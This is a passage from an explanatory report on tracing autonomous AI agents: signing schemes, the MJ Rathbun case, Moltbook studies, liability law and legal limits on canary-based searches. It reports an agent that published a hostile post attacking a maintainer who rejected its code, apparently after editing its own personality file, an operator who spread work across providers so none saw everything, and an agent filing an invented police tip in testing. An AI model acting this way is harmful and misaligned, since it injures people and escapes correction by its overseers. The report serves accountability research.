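The objection also assumes that a missing signature reveals nothing. Meunier and Major say this is true of today's web, where most requests are unsigned, but an unsigned agent would look suspicious if nearly all honest agents signed. Suppose a site receives 100 requests from agents, five of them harmful and unsigned, and 100 from people, who never sign. If the other 95 agent requests were signed, five of the 105 unsigned requests would be harmful.

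| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned agent requests that are harmful | All unsigned requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 34% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 4.7% |

The middle column applies only if the site can already tell agents from people. If it can't, a missing signature remains weak evidence no matter how many honest agents sign.

Adoption is probably a long way from 90%. There seems to be no independent count of signed requests, and Chen and colleagues measured declared names, not signatures. Cloudflare, which sells bot filtering, says its directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, but the directory counts bots whether or not they sign. Maynard gives more informative examples in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, although he works for Akamai, which also sells security to websites. Meta's Muse,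 with more than 5 million downloads by the end of September, doesn't sign its requests. OpenAI's Dots sign theirs when they run in the cloud but not when they fall back to the customer's own computer.

### Refusing unsigned agents

Services can answer the objection by refusing unsigned agents, or by letting them read pages but not log in or pay. Some have begun to block agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September, saying Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts in October, and United Airlines announced a block on unauthorised agents in November. Delta, however, lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. If refusals become common, honest developers will have a commercial reason to sign their agents, and harmful agents will be able to do less even when nobody can identify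 them.

Refusing access works best where people have to log in. The Financial Times told Digiday that one account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses. That is fewer than two articles per address, so a limit on each address would have missed the activity, but it was detectable because it all came from one account.

Web Bot Auth does little for the woman with the forty debt messages, because it covers web requests and her messages came by email. Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sending domain signs each message, but spammers also sign their mail, from domains they register for the purpose.

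Legislators could make identification compulsory. The proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the US would force disguised crawlers to declare themselves and their purpose, and publishers have asked the British government for a similar law. Such laws might change the behaviour of companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but they are unlikely to deter an anonymous harasser.

Refusing unsigned requests also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access helps journalists report news and researchers find security flaws. The EFF fears that proposals before the IETF would give websites a veto over such work, as well as over archives and accessibility tools. Web Bot Auth would make a refusal policy much easier to operate,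 although it doesn't itself create a veto, because the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

Such a policy would also make recognised keys more valuable to thieves, since a stolen key would give them access that sites deny to agents without one. Without revocation, a site could go on admitting the thief after the owner had discovered the theft.

Someone also has to decide which identities to trust. Any domain owner can publish a key directory, so a site that accepts every valid signature will readmit a blocked operator who buys a new domain. A site that accepts only approved identities needs a list, and few sites will maintain their own. In a webinar covered by Biometric Update, staff of the identity company Indicio pointed out that whoever runs a central list sees every booking an agent makes and can charge for each check. Indicio sells an alternative, but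 the concern is reasonable because Cloudflare already filters traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of bots and employs one of the draft's two editors.

The April 2026 IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* warns that identifying every bot could harm the open web. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* favours anonymous credentials, which an agent could present to a site a limited number of times without the site or the issuer being able to track it. Mozilla has started designing such a system with Cloudflare and others. It could limit scraping without a central list of names, but the lack of names would also make the credentials useless for tracing an agent to its author or owner.

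## Whether the operator meant it

Even if the woman who received the forty debt messages learns from a trace who runs the agent, she still won't know whether that person ordered the harassment, wrote careless instructions or never looked at what the agent was sending. An incident in February 2026 raised the same question in public, and nobody has settled it.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

Matplotlib is a charting library for the programming language Python. Its volunteer maintainers require a human to take part in every code contribution. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, had written up a small speed improvement as a first task for newcomers, and an account using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code for it. Willison (2026) judged the code clearly AI-generated and noticed crab and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a hint that it was run with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running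 agents.

Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where it had attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code only because an AI submitted it. The agent later published an apology.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is the main record of the case, a series of posts Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog as events developed. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.

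Robert Lehmann, who answered Shambaugh's call for forensic help, showed him how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack about 8 hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, but the record would look the same if an operator had ordered the attack, since an order takes only a few seconds to type.

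### The operator's account

Shambaugh invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. This test shows who controls an account, but not what they told the agent to do.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's last post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes their explanation at length. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything it did. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

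The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They say that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest a missing "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the operator never explained why they kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

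The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file resembles the elaborate prompts used to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator says they don't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared.

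Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without orders | 75% | Long posts in quick succession, an apology, no further attacks, a personality file that fits |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator who could message the agent throughout and waited six days to speak |
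| A person wrote the attack and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and reports of people posing as agents elsewhere |

The 75% covers both the case where the operator wrote a combative file and the case where the agent gradually made its own file combative by editing it. Shambaugh thinks what happened was somewhere between the two.

No outsider can verify the operator's account. Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, and he accepts that the operator may have made up the whole statement, including the file. The agent's blog carried a nearly identical copy of the file, but the operator could post to that blog, so that copy is not independent evidence. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself.

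### Why instruction and autonomy look alike

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that better detection tools could not settle such a case from the agent's output alone. They study search engines, which learn from what users click and post, and worry about what happens when many of those users are agents.

For each post p, they define a hidden value z that is 0 if the agent acted on its own and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees only X, which consists of the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. They conjecture that X cannot reveal z for an individual post. The argument runs as follows:

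1. An operator can privately give an agent any instructions before anyone starts observing it.
2. For any post an agent would write on its own, some instruction would lead it to write the same post. At the extreme, the operator could dictate the text and the time.
3. The observer sees the post and its reception, but not the instruction.
4. So every post that an agent wrote on its own is also one that a directed agent could have written, and the observer can't tell which happened.

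An operator can direct an agent to varying degrees, from telling it to "be helpful" to dictating what it does. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only the two extremes, because if an observer can't tell those apart, a finer scale won't help.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that both explanations are possible for every post, not that they are equally likely. Suppose one operator in 200 tells an agent to attack anyone who rejects its code, and the agent always obeys. Suppose other agents do this unprompted after one rejection in 1,000. In 200,000 rejections there would be 1,000 ordered attacks and 199 unprompted ones, so 83% of the attacks would be ordered. If only one operator in 10,000 gave such an order, 9% would be. The attack post could be word for word the same in both cases. The conjecture matters in practice because nobody knows these rates, and Shambaugh's odds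 depend on his guess at them.

### Looking for people behind Moltbook

Moltbook should have been a good place to measure such rates. It is a Reddit-like social network that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents to post on while their owners watched. It became famous when agents appeared to found a religion and discuss their own consciousness.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the platform's first 12 days. They ranked the accounts by outside signals such as reputation score, verified email and a link to an owner. The top 40% received an average of 2.71 upvotes per post and the bottom 40% received 1.73, so the signals can separate groups of accounts by quality. But they don't show whether an agent was acting autonomously or under direction, since a verified email address doesn't show who chose the words.

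The study also assumes that every poster was an AI agent, but there is good reason to doubt this. Fortune (2026) reports that Wiz, a security company, found only about 17,000 human owners behind some 1.6 million registered agents, and that a flaw let outsiders post as any agent. A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

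A high volume of posts is some evidence that the owner didn't write them by hand. An owner with 90 agents that each post five times a day would have to write 450 posts daily. But one instruction can steer all 90 agents, so high volume doesn't rule out that the owner directed the posts.

Shambaugh supports his 5% for a human impostor partly with a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people masquerading as bots. The figure comes from Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, but Li measured something else. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more for Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompting would disturb them. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

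CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The 54.8% doesn't measure how much of the activity was human-influenced, and it includes accounts whose owners occasionally prompt a genuine agent. Li had to exclude the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times, so the accounts classed as human-influenced were less than 10% of all accounts that posted.

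Irregular timing is also weak evidence of a person. An agent decides at each waking whether to post. If it posts at random with probability p, its CoV is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts at half of its wakings scores 0.71 and lands in the ambiguous group. A security breach also took the site offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. If the calculation counted that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for all 14 days would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced. (The start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart, which would raise the score further.)

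Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the shutdown is the main check on the method. Every agent needed a new login afterwards. In the first six hours, 87.7% of returning accounts had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that human-operated accounts came back first. But Li also explains a high share of regular accounts over the next three days by saying that autonomous agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

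Li's evidence is better on coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the early period, nearly all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, which is plausible, though the accounts' comments varied more in content than one would expect from a single script.

Other researchers are more cautious about the human share. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and 2.36 million posts, but says it can't determine whether a given account is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing Moltbook's verification to send spam. It treats even genuine agents as programmable personas, because their owners write the files that set their beliefs and posting rules. We therefore can't learn from Moltbook how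 often people pose as agents, on that site or on GitHub.

Timing helps in one case. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that an agent probably acted on its own if it reacted to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. But this rules out only live direction, since an operator could have told the agent a week earlier to attack anyone who rejected its code. Similarly, the debt collector's replies within seconds show that nobody is typing them, but someone may still have ordered the harassment.

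### Evidence of what the agent was told

The conjecture applies only to observers who can't see the agent's instructions, so evidence of those instructions could settle what its output can't.

GitHub's private records might show whether someone logged in to the account around the time of the attack. A login would suggest that the operator was present, but it wouldn't show what they told the agent.

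The saved configuration is more direct evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' instructions. But a file like SOUL.md contains standing instructions, not one-off messages, and an operator can change it before showing it to anyone. Shambaugh asked for the file's history because dated versions might show whether a person or the agent added the combative lines. The operator could also alter that history if it is kept on their own machine.

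Provider logs would be the best evidence of whether the operator intended the attack. An operator's order, like a hijacker's hidden text, has to reach the model to have any effect, so the model call that produced the attack should contain the order, or at least a summary of it. If the agent switches between providers, no single provider sees everything it did, but the one that handled a given post still receives the instructions behind it. According to the SOUL.md that the operator published, the agent starts each session fresh and relies on its files for memory. The provider that served the session behind the attack may therefore have logged SOUL.md as it stood that night, and an investigator could compare it with the published version.

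Such a log might show the final version of a line in the file but not who added it, because that edit could have been made in a session at another company. The operator might have written a message such as "respond how you want" out of indifference or as a hint. If the operator ran the model privately, or the provider had already deleted the records, there would be nothing to search.

### When intent matters

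Stopping an agent doesn't require knowing what its operator intended. GitHub could have suspended MJ Rathbun's account under any of Shambaugh's explanations, and a provider can cut off the debt collector whether its forty messages came from malice or a scheduling fault. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario hardly matters, because such harassment is now easy to produce, effective and hard to trace either way. He is right about the danger to others, but intent does affect what should happen to the operator. A careless operator may stop after a warning, while one who ordered the attack may open another account.

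Criminal law depends heavily on intent. After the Hugging Face intrusion, people also disputed whether to blame the agents or the company. The law professor Ryan Calo doubted that a prosecution would succeed, explaining in Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that the company or individual would have to be "at least reckless". Keith's *Panel* (2026) describes a congressional event where speakers likewise warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act.

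A civil claim for negligence can succeed without proof of intent. The victim must show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Some lawyers would make companies strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness either. If a court found that the MJ Rathbun operator was at least careless, it could hold them liable without deciding whether they had ordered the attack.

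Courts also infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Daniel Gervais and John Nay build on this in a white paper that Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises. They propose five factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was deployed. No court has to use these factors, but they would let a judge reach a decision without knowing what the operator privately wanted.

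### Responsibility once the operator is found

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks for guidance in agency law, the rules for people who act through others. Under these rules, a principal (the person who delegates) is liable for an agent's wrongdoing if the principal authorised it or approved it afterwards. The principal is also liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt doesn't claim that these rules apply directly to software.

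MJ Rathbun's authority for the attack is debatable. The operator told it to respond without asking, but its personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole. Kolt observes that instructions are nearly always incomplete, so the law expects human agents to interpret them reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification, which this operator had told MJ Rathbun not to do.

The negligence rule fits better. By the operator's own account, they barely supervised an agent with a combative personality, let it publish without review and kept it running after the harm was obvious. That account is their best defence against a charge of malice, but it is also close to an admission of poor supervision.

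Kolt warns against borrowing agency law uncritically. If liability depended on how much control the operator had, operators could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, by reading the post before it went out. Kolt also doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave unpredictably. Calo expects foreseeability to become easier to prove now that such incidents have begun to happen.

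There is little case law. Calo noted in August 2026 that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if someone sued it over the Hugging Face intrusion. The closest ruling concerns a chatbot, not an agent. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a traveller about a bereavement discount in 2022, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

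Legislators are moving in the same direction. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In October, two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make the builders and business users of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause divides the cost between the provider and its customer, but it would not normally bind a victim who never signed it.

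### Several agents, several companies

Responsibility is harder to divide when agents from different companies cause harm together. Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, imagines company X's agent passing work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. No person chose that combination. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI, but doesn't settle which of them should pay.

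Existing legal doctrines each depend on something missing here. The rules on component parts are written for manufacturers that choose their parts in advance, whereas these agents choose one another while they work. An employer is liable for an employee's acts because it authorised the work, but here authorisation may not carry over from one company to the next. Courts could treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but to divide the fault they would need to know what each agent told the next.

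If the victim lost $30,000, joint and several liability would let her collect all of it from any one of the companies, which could then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportional liability, she would have to show that X was, say, 60% at fault, which she could hardly do without records of each handoff. Srinivasan wants regulators to require such records. One option he suggests is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That would give the developer a strong reason to keep the delegation records that standards bodies are still designing, since without them it would usually have to pay.

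## Who may trace an agent, and under what controls

A provider that can find the woman's harasser in its logs can find other customers the same way, and some people will ask it to for bad reasons. Chocron and colleagues set four conditions for ethical use of their protocol. Only authorised parties should make requests. Providers should log each request for auditing. Staff should review a match through the provider's abuse or legal process before anyone acts on it, and the threshold for a match should suit the consequences of a mistake. All four are sensible, but deciding who carries them out is the hard part.

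### Who authorises a request

Chocron and colleagues would accept requests from any accountable organisation, not only the police, as long as each request has a "legitimate basis". They don't define that phrase, so in practice the provider would decide what it covers. Checking a requester's credentials shows only who sent the request, not whether it has a legitimate basis.

A judge can decide whether the police have a good enough reason to trace an agent. Private requesters are harder to control, because the US Constitution's limits on searches apply to the government, not companies. A shopping site could describe a rival's price-checking agent as an attack and ask a provider who owns it. Police who couldn't persuade a judge might ask a friendly platform to file the request for them. US courts treat a company as part of the government when it searches on the government's behalf, but the account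 holder would have to discover the arrangement before challenging it.

It would help to separate stopping an agent from naming its operator. If a platform asked, the provider could search, check the match and suspend the customer, but withhold the name until a court ordered its release. The woman who received the forty debt messages would get them stopped fairly quickly, and would need the court only if she wanted to sue.

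### What an audit can show

Suppose the provider logs who made each tracing request, which signals and time window they gave, which sessions matched and which employees opened them. An auditor can then establish that the requester was on the approved list, that the window was narrow and that a person reviewed the match before the provider suspended anyone. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the provider suspended the right account, because a false match produces the same entries as a true one. To measure mistakes, auditors need test cases with known answers. They could run a few agents of their own on the provider's service, mix requests to trace them in with the real ones, and add requests for made-up signals, which should match nothing.

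The log also doesn't show how the authority chose its signals. The protocol calls for a random selection, but an authority that wanted to unmask a particular writer could study her published work and pick habits she already has. Suppose her chatbot conversations show nine of the 30 listed habits. If the authority draws five at random and the provider requires three, she matches by chance with probability

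(C(9,3) × C(21,2) + C(9,4) × C(21,1) + C(9,5)) / C(30,5) = 20,412 / 142,506 ≈ 14%.

If the authority picks all five signals from her nine, she will match every time, provided the detector works. To prevent this, an independent body could draw the signals, or the authority could give the auditor its selection before planting anything.

Searching for exact strings allows a simpler abuse. Any long and unusual passage can serve as a canary, so an authority could submit a paragraph from a leaked memo and ask which account pasted it into a chatbot. The answer might identify a journalist or the journalist's source. The provider can guard against this by requiring evidence of where the authority planted the text and when an agent read it.

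Chocron and colleagues don't name an auditor. The provider's staff know its systems best, but they would be checking their employer. For police requests, the judge who approved the search could receive a report of what it returned, as US judges do after an ordinary search warrant. Private requests involve no judge, so a regulator or an outside firm would have to audit them.

### Matching the threshold to the harm

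The fourth condition amounts to a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that a match is right, B the harm that acting on a correct match prevents, and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

If suspending an innocent business does ten times as much harm as letting the agent run for another week, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, to justify suspension. Two independent matches at the strict conversation setting would be enough, since they gave about 94% in the earlier example. A single match, at about 4%, would justify only an action whose harm to an innocent customer is less than a twenty-fourth of its benefit when the match is correct, such as preserving the session's log.

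The protocol has the authority set the threshold, but p depends on how many sessions were active, which only the provider knows. It would be better if the authority stated how it plans to use the result, and the provider set the threshold and refused to return more than a fixed number of accounts.

### Searching everyone to find one

To find one session, the provider tests every session active in the window. Police already use two kinds of search that work like this. A geofence warrant requires a company to list the phones near a crime, and a keyword warrant requires a search engine to list the people who looked up a phrase, such as a victim's address. Lawyers call both reverse warrants, because police start with data and look for a suspect.

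The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant for Google's location records of phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google gave them data on 19 unnamed users. Police narrowed the list to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then got the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

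On 29 June 2026 the court decided, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain such records, even if the records cover only two hours and come from a company. The US Constitution therefore generally requires a valid warrant. The court didn't decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that the search was unconstitutional. She noted that police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, the records of three of the nine showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. A provider asked to trace an agent would be in Google's position, and the public would depend on its willingness to contest the request.

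Courts also disagree about whether searching everyone's data is in itself unlawful, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains. In *United States v. Smith*, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that a geofence warrant was an unlawful general search because Google had to search 592 million accounts to comply. In *People v. Seymour*, a case about a fatal house fire, Colorado's Supreme Court held that narrow search terms greatly reduce the intrusion, however large the database.

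| Search | What investigators start with | What the company searches | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence (*Chatrie*) | A 150-metre circle and one hour | Location records of over 500 million users | 19 users, later 3 names |
| Keyword (*Seymour*) | The address of the fire and about two weeks | Google's search records | 5 internet addresses |
| Canary, exact string | A planted code and a few minutes | Say, 10,000 active sessions | Sessions that received the code |
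| Canary, meaning (3 of 5 signals) | Five planted properties and a few minutes | Say, 10,000 active sessions | About 150 unrelated sessions, plus the right one if the provider hosts it |

A search for an exact string fares well under Colorado's approach because nobody else is likely to have typed RMA-7T4Q19. It could still fail under the Fifth Circuit's approach, though 10,000 sessions is far fewer than 592 million accounts.

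A canary search is easier to justify than a geofence in one respect, because the authority put the text in front of the agent and so has good reason to expect it in some provider's log. But the authority usually doesn't know which provider that is. A US warrant requires a "fair probability" that the evidence is in the place police want to search. If ten providers are equally likely to host the agent, the chance for each is 10%, and in at least nine of the ten searches police will go through the conversations of customers with no link to the case. A court could reasonably ask for a fingerprint or some other lead to one provider first.

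Germany's code of criminal procedure has long allowed the same type of search. Police can obtain the records of every phone that used a particular mobile mast during a set period, normally with a judge's approval.

### Do prompts have the same protection?

Most known uses of chatbot logs in criminal cases start from a suspect. Levenson (2026), in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, describes a Florida murder case in which prosecutors quoted a defendant's questions to ChatGPT about putting a person in a dumpster. In the 2025 warrant, investigators instead started from two prompts and asked OpenAI to find the account. Pfefferkorn considers that warrant acceptable because it described one exchange so exactly that a false match was very unlikely.

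According to heise online's *Precedent*, investigators used that warrant to find the account and to demand the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. A warrant to trace an agent could easily demand as much, although the woman's complaint gives the police no reason to read everything else her harasser asked a chatbot. A judge could approve the identification first and require a second application for the other data.

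Lawyers who spoke to Levenson in the spring thought that people had no expectation of privacy in AI chats. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* made that view much less secure. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt, at least for digital data, on the old doctrine that people lose their privacy in whatever they give a company. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the criminal defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues that the same reasoning covers keyword searches and AI prompts. The advisory is written for lawyers who want to win such cases, but it acknowledges a ruling against them in Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, where judges reasoned that someone who types a search and presses Enter has chosen to share it.

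The defence lawyers probably have the better argument. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, which reveals at least as much as two hours of their movements. The Supreme Court also compared location records to emails and documents that users regard as their own.

### Does it help that the search stays inside the provider?

In response to the privacy objection, Chocron and colleagues argue that one more automatic test of the same text exposes very little, because the search stays on the provider's computers and returns only a short list of candidates.

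This answer is good for exact strings but weaker for semantic canaries. In the table's example, the search flags about 150 innocent sessions, nearly eight times the number of people Google listed at the first step in *Chatrie*. A stranger has to read those sessions to find the right one, and will learn, and may report, whatever else they contain. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes a Florida woman, who reportedly used Claude as a diary, facing charges after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police.

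Ordinary safety monitoring flagged that woman's conversations. A customer whose session matches a canary by chance has done even less to attract attention, because the system flagged a writing style, not a threat. Providers could bar reviewers from using such sessions for any other purpose, except to prevent death or serious injury.

### Anonymity and recourse

Many people have good reasons to use agents anonymously. A reporter's agent may check a ministry's website every hour for documents removed without notice. A dissident abroad may use one to translate and post articles, and a security researcher may use one to probe for flaws. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Chatrie* (2023) argued at an earlier stage of the case that geofence warrants burden the freedoms of speech and the press. A search that could reveal who gave a chatbot a leaked document would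 burden those freedoms at least as much.

Tracing agents can also expose ordinary users' private information. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would normally learn only that someone looked at flights, but the agent's instructions reveal the person's medical condition, budget and secret job interview. Flanagan worries most that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents will let different services connect one person's activities.

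Removing names from the flagged sessions would not solve this. A language model can compare the style and personal details of an unnamed conversation with what people have published under their own names, and suggest who wrote it. As an authority learns more from a session, it depends less on the provider for the name.

The woman with the forty messages also has a strong claim to a trace, because without one she has nobody to sue and no way to make the messages stop. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Complete anonymity would also protect people who use agents to silence others, including critics and reporters who rely on anonymity themselves.

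These claims conflict less if anonymity means that the public can't learn a name but a court can. A dissident would still need protection from courts that serve the government they oppose. Such a dissident may be safer running a model on their own machine.

### Requests made in bad faith

Some requesters will lie about their reasons. A company could report the agent behind a run of bad reviews as a spammer to learn which customer is complaining. An official could describe an agent's many requests for public records as an attack on the office's systems. The provider would have trouble detecting either lie, since the messages would be real and the agent might well be sending a lot of them.

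A complaint could also be entirely false. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents submitted an invented witness tip to a police murder portal during testing. Eamonn Maguire of Proton, which sells a privacy-focused assistant, warns that people could direct agents to make false reports at scale. An authority should therefore have a person confirm a complaint with the victim before planting anything.

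People on both sides of US politics worry about political misuse. Several members of Congress wrote to Google in 2022 about geofence warrants in abortion investigations, and in 2023 the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked how investigators had used them after the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status, whether prosecutors will seek out a friendly judge, and whether Sam Altman's ties to the Trump administration affect how the company responds. She does not claim that any of this has happened.

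Tracing is harder to control when requests come from several countries, because nobody knows where the operator lives when the search begins. A request from one country's police therefore covers customers in every country unless the provider excludes some. OpenAI, for example, serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company under Irish law, and its US company serves others. A provider could search only the accounts that the requesting country's law reaches, but it would miss an operator abroad. Or it could require that the act be a crime both in the requesting country and where the account holder lives, as many extradition treaties do. That rule would still let police trace a fraudster, but not someone who insulted a president if that is legal where they live.

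The number of requests matters as much as the motives behind them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) warns that AI companies will see similar growth if they start complying with broad requests. Google later moved location records onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI provider can't fully copy this because it has to receive the text to run the model, but it can store less of it.

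EFF also wants AI companies to resist bulk orders. OpenAI's current policy requires a warrant or equivalent for conversations, while xAI's lists "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which applies to what.

### Notice, appeal and penalties

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps each request secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense during the search, since a warned operator would stop reading the planted messages, but they don't say when it ends. If it never ends, nobody can challenge a wrong match.

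A law could let a judge delay notice for a fixed period, say 90 days, and require a new decision for each extension. When the delay ended, the provider would tell anyone whose name it had disclosed or whose conversation an employee had read. It wouldn't have to notify the other 9,850 customers in the example, because a machine tested their sessions and kept nothing. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would contest a gag order that stops it from telling a user, a choice left to the company if the law sets no limit.

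Notice is useful only if the account holder can respond. A garden-shop chain whose key was stolen would need to know when the matching session took place, which network it came from, and why the account was suspended. The appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and the provider should keep the logs until the appeal ends. A business that depends on the account also needs a quick interim decision, since a successful appeal after six weeks may come too late.

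Published figures would show whether requests are growing. The main table in OpenAI's reports leaves out national security requests, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. For tracing, the useful figures would be how many sessions each search tested, how many it flagged, how many accounts the provider disclosed, and how many of those turned out to be wrong. If 500 searches led to 40 disclosures and 15 of those were reversed, the public would learn that more than a third of the disclosures were wrong, which an audit of the paperwork would miss.

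Penalties matter because courts often admit evidence from a defective search. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fifth Circuit did the same in *Smith*, and NC Criminal Law expects *Chatrie* will not help the defendant himself. Police who expect to keep the evidence have little reason to draft a narrower request. A provider or regulator could instead suspend an authority that files a false request, and a law could let wrongly identified customers claim compensation from whoever caused the mistake.

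### What the law requires now

The main US statute on disclosure, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data the government wants. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers are the "contents" of electronic communications under the Act, and that police therefore need a warrant for them. The investigators who sought the 2025 ChatGPT warrant cited the Act in their application, though she concedes they may simply have copied a template.

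The Act doesn't require a provider to keep prompts, but it lets the government make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while officials obtain the necessary order. The woman could ask the police to use this power on the day she complains, if they know by then which provider to ask. The Act also generally allows a provider to give account records, though not the content of conversations, to a private party without a court order, so a platform's abuse team may face fewer legal obstacles than the police.

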